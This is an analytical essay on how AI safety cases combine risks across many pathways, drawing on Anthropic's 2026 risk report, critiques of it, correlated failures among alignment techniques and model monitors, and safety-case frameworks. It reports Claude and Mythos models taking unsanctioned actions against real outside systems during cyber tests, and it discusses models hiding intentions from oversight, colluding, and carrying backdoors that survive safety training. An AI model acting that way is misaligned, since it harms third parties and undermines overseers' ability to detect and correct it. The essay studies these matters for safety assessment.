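The listed terms add up to 0.4% of a catastrophe. If the unlisted and engineered terms were 0.3% each, the overall total would be 1%, and most of it would come from outside the eight pathways. The three listed terms are small for different reasons. Known misalignment is certain but mild. Pervasive misalignment probably does not exist, but it would be very dangerous, so new evidence about it could change the total quickly.

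Anthropic concluded that its claims made the listed risk very low, but rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz noticed that the formula ruled out a lower rating. A sum of harms cannot be smaller than any of its parts, and Claim 8 puts the engineered part at "low". Anthropic still wrote that its arguments would probably support "very low". Readers cannot easily tell which rating is right, because Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

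### What depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight used to evaluate and control it. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. Mowshowitz thought Claim 1 was probably true for now, but was sceptical of this evidence because a model with such capabilities might also recognise that it was being tested.

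Claim 1 matters because Anthropic often argues that staff looked for a certain kind of misalignment and did not find it. Finding none is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have left some trace. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it listed the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than expected among the report's limitations. Like the cosmic-ray argument about the Large Hadron Collider, Claim 1 is a shared claim that also gives some assurance against unlisted dangers.

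The other claims depend on it to different degrees. For Claim 2, staff have seen current models misbehave and judged that the models were trying too hard to complete a task, not pursuing a hidden aim. They observed the misbehaviour directly, but inferred the absence of a hidden aim partly from not having seen one.

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, depends on Claim 1 more heavily. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

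- Earlier Claude models came from similar training and showed no misalignment of this kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
- The training used for these particular models probably did not produce such misalignment.
- The alignment assessment would probably have found it.

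Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are supposed to support "very unlikely". Four independent arguments that each cut the odds of misalignment to a quarter would together cut them by a factor of 256. But these arguments are not independent. The first explicitly assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in earlier models, and the others also rely on misalignment being visible to some extent. The true reduction should therefore be smaller, though the argument gives no way to calculate by how much.

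In Claim 4, Anthropic makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence because staff have fewer chances to observe it. Anthropic adds that current models would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that they aren't capable enough to do that. This argument would still have some force even if a model could hide its intentions. Mowshowitz doubted that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since the context that triggers it might be one in which the model has a lot to gain.

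Claim 5 concerns what happens after a model starts to misbehave. For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that the model would probably have to make several attempts, that many of them would take place where monitoring applies, and that staff would detect at least one and intervene. More attempts make detection more likely, which supports the developer's argument. A monitor that caught only 10% of attempts would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. That advantage would shrink if the model made fewer attempts or if the monitor's misses were correlated. The argument also requires time to undo the damage, so Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately.

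Claim 6 is weaker for pervasive misalignment, which it describes as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz rejected even that, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has escaped detection, so staff would probably fail to mitigate its effects too. This is the conditioning problem that Harms raised about Bentham's Bulldog's stages. In the invented example, raising the share of harm not prevented from 40% to 90% would increase the listed total from 0.4% to 0.65%. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were also 5% instead of 1%, the listed total would reach 2.45%.

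Claims 7 and 8 depend on Claim 1 less directly. Claim 8 relies mainly on technical difficulty and lack of motive. Claim 7 relies on rebuttals of the eight pathways, and many of those rebuttals assume that staff would notice an attempt.

### Is the list long enough?

For Claim 7, Anthropic's staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities they came up with. They argued that each pathway is either unlikely to occur or one the company would detect or mitigate before it caused catastrophic harm. The inference is that any unlisted pathway would probably fail to cause catastrophe for similar reasons.

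In 2025, Anthropic declined to argue that its list was sufficient. The August formula needs a stronger claim because it includes a separate term, H(unlisted), which must be given a value. Making the term explicit is an improvement, but the main evidence for a low value is a search by the developer's own staff, which cannot reveal what they failed to imagine. In the car experiment, even professional mechanics gave too little weight to branches missing from the diagram.

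Mowshowitz found the list useful but did not think it could do what Claim 7 requires. If a developer designs its safeguards with eight dangers in mind, their success against those eight is poor evidence that they would work against a ninth. The eight would be a much more informative test if the developer had not prepared for them. Mowshowitz also objected to a pattern in the rebuttals, in which Anthropic argues that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely and infers that the danger as a whole is unlikely.

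Anthropic could reply that some of its safeguards apply beyond the pathways it lists. If models cannot act covertly, they should also fail at unlisted schemes that require secrecy. This reply depends on the assumption that severe harm requires secrecy, which the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case questioned.

Even a perfect list of pathways would also miss some harms because of how Anthropic defines misalignment. Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company sets for Claude. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz reported an objection from Soares that an AI could do harm, or create a misaligned system, merely by being careless when it starts up other agents. Harm that begins with carelessness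 is in neither H(listed) nor H(unlisted), because both terms cover only misaligned computations. A correct rating of H can therefore leave out part of the danger from the same models.

### The 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after the date the August report covers, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

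The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In all these tests, the models ran without the cyber misuse safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

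None of the eight pathways describes these events. Four concern Anthropic's safety research, its code and the training of future models. Self-exfiltration also involves outside systems, but in that pathway the model escapes to run elsewhere rather than intruding on a third party during an assigned task. A rogue deployment takes place inside the company. The last two pathways concern models that other AI developers or governments use for their own work. The leak pathway, which Anthropic had dropped, would not have covered the incidents either.

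The incidents do not refute Claim 7, however, because it covers only routes to catastrophe and none of the incidents was catastrophic. They are better understood as precursors, like the near misses that the Lewis group looked for when it asked whether reactor analysts had overlooked an accident sequence. If a model will break into an unrelated organisation's systems to finish a test, a more capable one might do the same to a hospital network or a power company, and the August list has no entry for that.

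The formula also handles these incidents oddly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in documents accompanying earlier models, so the misalignment was known even though the pathway was unlisted. The formula separates known from unknown misalignment only within H(listed), so any catastrophic harm from known misalignment through an unlisted pathway would fall into H(unlisted), where only Claim 7 keeps the rating low. The formula has no separate term for the failure of operational security, which was not misalignment, although the four incidents with Anthropic's testing partner could not have happened without it.

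The search for incidents also provides evidence about how well Anthropic detects misbehaviour. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident only in August, about seven months after it happened. They then ran a first-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Mowshowitz took the delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour.

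That criticism is fair for test transcripts, which are an important part of the evidence for Claim 3. It applies less clearly to Claim 5, which relies on monitoring everyday use inside the company. The larger scan is also good evidence that such incidents had been rare, but rarity across hundreds of millions of transcripts does not show that a model is safe in the situations that matter most. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the UK institute's runs, in which it had a difficult hacking task and could reach a real network.

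Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's tests when it published the report. Mowshowitz pointed out that the report's structure does not deal directly with cyber risks, even though they changed its conclusion. Anthropic treated the incidents as a reason for general uncertainty rather than as a ninth pathway or a larger H(unlisted). Raising the rating was right, but without numbers nobody can check whether one level was enough.

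### METR's review of October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

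METR could consistently accept the conclusion while finding the argument inadequate. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, METR seems to have thought that the argument was fairly likely to be flawed, but that disaster was unlikely even if it was. Even if Anthropic was wrong about its models' goals or about its monitoring, the models probably could not yet have caused a catastrophe.

This leaves the low rating with much less support than it had in the pilot report. In 2025 Anthropic said that its evidence on capabilities, alignment and safeguards was all essential, and that a substantial change in any one could substantially increase the risk. METR's verdict rests mainly on capabilities. Limited capability is a good shared claim while it holds, because it does not require anyone to understand a model's motives. But it weakens as models become more capable, as Barrett and colleagues expect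 of inability arguments in general.

The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers wrote that they had not changed any of their conclusions during the publication process.

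### Separate ratings for separate threats

Both the pilot and the August report give one overall rating for misalignment, but neither reaches it by adding up the risk from each pathway. The pilot combines nine individual assessments and three general claims into a single rating by judgement. The August report does write out a sum, but its terms are types of misalignment, described in words rather than numbers. It also assesses the eight pathways individually, but does not use those assessments in the sum.

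The August report also covers risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for cybersecurity, counts four threat models, because Anthropic assesses novel and non-novel weapons separately. Each has its own rating, and none is above "low". Anthropic does not appear to have combined the ratings. If "low" meant at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, four such ratings would allow a total risk of up to 4%. Anthropic could reasonably say that the threats need different safeguards, but someone deciding whether its models are safe enough overall would need the total.

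A missing threat model affects that total in the same way as a missing pathway. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic did not treat cyber risk as a core threat model, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

Individual ratings can also be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The company then raised its February risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". One correction is not enough to estimate how often such ratings are wrong, but it shows that a rating can depend on a safeguard with an undetected flaw.

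The threats are also not independent. The main concern about automated research is that AI could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress because of such automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The reviewers, who had extensive access to private data, still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the capability limits that METR's October verdict on misalignment relied on may not last as long as the earlier pace of progress would suggest.

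## Alignment techniques that can fail for the same reason

Anthropic usually gave more than one reason for thinking a pathway unlikely, such as the model's lack of motive and the company's monitoring. Engineers call this defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can fail without causing a disaster. They often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

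Safety cases often assign a low probability to a single pathway because they rely on layered safeguards. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of making a serious attempt at some harm, and an automated monitor and a human reviewer would each miss the attempt one time in five. If their misses are independent, the pathway has a 2% chance of leading to harm. If the reviewer misses half of what the monitor misses, the chance is 5%. Across eight independent pathways like this one, the total risk would rise from 14.9% to 33.7%.

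Alignment techniques are the methods developers use to make a model's goals and behaviour safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released in October 2025, Dung and Mai (2026) asked how far these techniques share weaknesses. Leonard Dung is the philosopher who commented on the survival stories, and Florian Mai is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Bonn.

They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk is 1 in 10 billion when they fail independently and 10% when they always fail together. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. If one in ten of each technique's failures has a cause that defeats all ten, as in the beta-factor model for reactors, the risk is about 1%, the same as with the single technique.

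### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai examined these techniques:

- **Human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
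- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.

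A failure mode, in their sense, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They considered seven:

- **Safety tax:** safety costs so much, in money or performance, that developers will not pay for it.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
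- **Collusion:** AIs that should check one another work together against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that they judged the technique vulnerable.

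| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
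| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai filled in the cells by reasoning about how each technique works. Human feedback avoids collusion because no second AI takes part in the rating. AI feedback adds a second AI, so the two systems might collude. Debate is vulnerable to extreme capabilities because a person has to follow the argument, which they compare to a gorilla judging a debate between humans. Representation engineering has a low safety tax and can target the internal features behind emergent misalignment, but a model that became deceptive early might already be able to trick it. Iterated amplification has a high safety tax because a person must break down every task.

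According to the paper's text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and capability jumps are a failure mode of Scientist AI. The paper's table is more optimistic on all three points.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most, sharing the same six failure modes. Human feedback has five of those six, so if a developer already uses it, adding the other two would not close any of its gaps. Dung and Mai explain that all three rely on the standard way of training language models. They are also the easiest techniques for developers to adopt. Scientist AI has the fewest definite failure modes, with one in the table and two in the text, but its safety tax may stop companies from using it.

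Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only failure mode that the table marks "Yes" for both. But the combination is less secure than this single overlap suggests. If debate proves too expensive, developers will be left with representation engineering, which is vulnerable to early deception. Debate also protects against deception only if the debaters are willing to expose each other rather than collude.

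### Shared conditions and shared failures

Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and they say that neither list of seven is exhaustive. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which might prevent harm even if every technique in the table failed. A developer's defences as a whole could therefore be less likely to fail together than the table suggests.

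Two techniques that share a failure mode will not necessarily fail together. Suppose early deception has a 30% chance of arising, and each of two techniques fails half the time when it arises and never otherwise. Each technique then has a 15% chance of failing, and an analyst who assumed independence would estimate a 2.25% chance that both fail. The correct chance is 7.5% if the techniques fail independently once deception has arisen, and 15% if they always fail together. A "Yes" in the table does not distinguish between these two cases.

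A few experiments have tested techniques in combination. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could all fail to remove it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that researchers had proposed unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training models to refuse requests. Later work found that the two methods had similar effects.

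### Different models, same mistakes

Researchers have much more data on whether models make the same errors than on whether alignment techniques fail for the same reason. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

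Two models may share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers tempt every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for how tempting other models found each wrong answer. Their score is 0 when two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and its maximum is 1. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The adjustment helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but the unadjusted rate of shared wrong answers also matters for safety, because a mistake that tempts every model is itself a shared cause of failure.

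Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer.

Multiplying error rates becomes more misleading as models improve. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports how often copies of a model misread their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% of the time with the stronger Opus 5.5. Three copies were all wrong 16% of the time with the weaker model and 9% with the stronger one. If their errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Assuming independence would therefore underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor of about 5 for the weaker model and about 60 for the stronger one.

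Another way to express the overlap is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, then

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree on this task, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

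The size of the effect varies with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent estimates.

Models used to estimate risk can also make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A developer who asked three such models how likely a failure pathway was would learn little more than by asking one.

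### When one model checks another

Developers already use models to check other models, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts for incidents. A reviewing model that shares the blind spots of the model it checks will tend to miss the errors that model is most likely to make.

Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to grade another's. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges favoured models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a rival, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller model had scored 41% and the rival 51%.

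A monitor's average detection rate can overstate how well it protects against a particular model. If a model makes a dangerous error in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous errors on average, the expected rate of missed errors is 1 in 1,000 tasks. But if the monitor misses 40% of that model's errors, the rate is 4 in 1,000.

These studies mostly concern honest mistakes on questions with known answers. Two models might share a misconception about law and still both recognise sabotage, and spotting a harmful action may be easier than answering a hard question. But models might also be willing to collude, which correlations between honest mistakes would not reveal. Developers should not use the percentages above directly in a safety case as the chance that a monitor misses an attack.

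Using a model from another company helps with only some shared weaknesses. Two monitors from different companies will both miss whatever is left out of the transcript they read. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component does not defeat every layer.

### The value of overlapping layers

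Adding a layer of protection still reduces risk when its failures are only partly correlated with those of the existing layers, because it can catch problems they miss, unless people relax the existing layers in response.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson showed that programmers working separately from the same specification often made the same mistakes. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote the programs, and 48 programs passed the initial screening. In a million random tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

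Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in threes and took majority votes. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios had none. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of individual failures. Voting helped, but if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for a trio would have been below one.

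The benefit also depends on how the layers combine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote fails whenever most of the models are wrong. If each monitor can stop an action by itself, the system fails only when all of them miss the danger, but it also raises more false alarms.

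*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of combining techniques, acknowledges that a powerful misaligned AI might defeat them all at once. It argues that this is harder than it sounds because the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. This is a reason to expect the techniques' failures to be less than perfectly correlated, but it is a weaker reason if the AI helped to build the defences.

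### Measuring joint failure

To measure the correlation between the layers' failures, developers need to run every layer on the same cases and record which layers fail on each one. If one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 10% when tested separately, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

Even knowing how often each pair of layers fails together is not enough to determine how often all of them do. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time and each pair fails together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. All three might never fail together, or they might do so 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% that full independence implies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar gap in practice. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation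 of every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8.1%.

Showing that joint failures are rare requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that all the layers fail together less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer would need about 30,000 independent cases with no joint failure. Those cases would also have to resemble the attempts that matter, including ones chosen to get past every layer.

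*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, supplements failure counts with a manual check for whether failures that look different have the same underlying cause. Researchers could study alignment techniques in a similar way by creating a condition such as early deception in test models, then applying the techniques separately and together. They could then replace each "Yes" in Dung and Mai's table with a failure rate and measure how often two techniques fail on the same model.

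## Checks for a safety case with many pathways

Even if developers measured how often their safeguards fail together, they would still have to combine the results into a judgement about the whole system. Published frameworks for AI safety cases handle this step differently, and some leave it out.

### From separate pathways to one verdict

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case as an argument that the probability of AI systems causing a catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. A developer builds the argument in six steps:

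1. Describe the AI systems, the people and software around them, and the deployment decision.
2. Break "catastrophe" down into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from an AI.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the monitor that checks its outputs.
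5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

The developer can also give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities with two rules:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The "or" rule works however strongly A and B are correlated, because it uses the chance of A in cases where B has not happened.

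The total risk is easy to overlook at step 5. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues write that the developer must show that each subsystem has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome. Their detailed account sets a stricter aim of estimating the chance that at least one subsystem does so. The difference matters because a company may run millions of copies of a model. If a million copies each had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the total could reach 0.1%, the entire example threshold.

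Simply adding up the risk from every copy can also overstate the total, because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose a developer will shut down all its systems as soon as it catches one serious attempt. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. For independent attempts, the chance of this is at most

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed, the total chance of success is at most 10%, no matter how many attempts are planned, provided that being caught ends the attempts. The usual formula for independent events would give 63% for 100 attempts and nearly 100% for 1,000.

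That reassurance has limits. An AI might learn from attempts that fail unnoticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. Many AIs might also act at once, before anyone could respond. Step 6 covers such cases, including simultaneous cyberattacks and a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safety training) that spreads from one AI to the next.

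### Ruling out cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a more detailed argument, for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, then divides the conventional ones into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one of these, the AI helps a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

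Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. Here, they are puzzles that involve finding or exploiting a software vulnerability. If the model cannot help the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer treats the risk model as ruled out. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning also covers many attacks that nobody has listed, provided the puzzles resemble real attacks and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

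Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so the diagram covers them all. But the developer can't test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a plan to revise the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might occur faster than the developer could respond.

Goemans and colleagues address the total in two places. In a footnote to an example about cyber risk models, they presume that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. At the top of the template, they include a separate claim that the developer has found all the major dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that the combined risk is acceptable. They put this claim outside the template's scope and expect developers to support it mainly with third-party assessments.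 Stating the assumption lets a reviewer challenge it, but someone still has to add up the risks.

### The view from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for departing from practice in industries such as aviation. In their view, AI developers too often argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as bird strikes on propellers are only one part of the safety argument. They want developers to collect evidence from the start of a system's design until its retirement, keep a log of hazards and document any risk that remains.

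A hazard log might catch pathways that a team would miss if it wrote its list just before release, but it does not produce a total risk. In the paper's example safety case, the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact rests on arguments that the developer has controlled two hazards: deceptive alignment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Feakins and colleagues say these are two of many possible hazards, but their explanation has no step for adding the risks together.

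### Risk assessment with bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers developed for reactors. Assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to the outside world, along with the parts of society it could harm. They write scenarios tracing how each could lead to damage, including some in which two features of the system are dangerous only in combination. They then rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale that runs from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion.

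A spreadsheet converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. The resulting report card gives the highest level in each category and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios would not dilute severe ones, as they would in an average. However, the report card would show the same maximum for ten equally likely, equally harmful scenarios as for one of them, even though the total risk would be ten times as high if no two could occur together. Another output counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which a reader could use to attempt a rough sum.

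The paper recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link events through conditional probabilities, for pathways that overlap. It also suggests using the framework to meet requirements for risk analysis and risk acceptance in the third draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The maximum would help a developer judge whether each risk is acceptable, but the developer would need a total to judge the overall risk.

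### Defeaters and the sum of doubts

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines a defeater as a doubt or objection that challenges a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Goemans and colleagues include several defeaters in their template. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and some attack methods may be secret for national security reasons.

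Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, centers on defeaters, or objections, and separates those that have been refuted from residual doubts. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in a claim should depend on how many defeaters the developer has dealt with and how severe they were. The developer also adds up the significance of the residual doubts and includes the total when calculating confidence.

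A simpler measure only counts defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that the developer has resolved eight of ten. The notation does not show whether the two unresolved defeaters are trivial or fatal.

Adding the probabilities that each premise is false gives an upper limit on the chance that an argument fails, a rule that Makinson applied to the preface paradox. For example, an argument that needs three premises, with doubts of 1%, 2% and 5%, has at most an 8% chance of failing.

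In Ord and colleagues' formula, if a failed argument would leave a 5% chance of catastrophe, an 8% chance that the argument fails adds 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, rather than 8.

Adding up the doubts about each rebuttal can also count the same doubt several times. Suppose eight rebuttals all rely on one claim that has a 10% chance of being false, and have no other weaknesses. Adding the doubts gives 80%, but the chance that at least one rebuttal fails is only 10%, because they all fail together. A developer can avoid this by identifying the shared claim and counting its doubt once, but must also consider how dangerous the system would be if all eight rebuttals failed together.

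### Seven checks

A developer or reviewer can apply the following checks to a safety case with many pathways. Some come from published proposals, and the others are inferences from the mathematics of combined risks and from experience with reactors, colliders and AI.

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the total risk and the threshold it must meet | Published: part of the definition used by Clymer and colleagues |
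| Calculate the total under several assumptions about dependence | Inference from the bounds on combined probabilities |
| Map the claims that several rebuttals share | Inference, though Wisakanto and colleagues propose networks for overlapping pathways |
| Give unlisted pathways a probability | Inference, though Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks |
| Have a separate team extend the list | Published: similar to the "risk cases" of Clymer and colleagues |
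| Compare the sum with a direct estimate of the whole | Inference from experiments on judging parts and wholes |
| Record what the scope excludes | Published: Buhl and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues |

### An invented case

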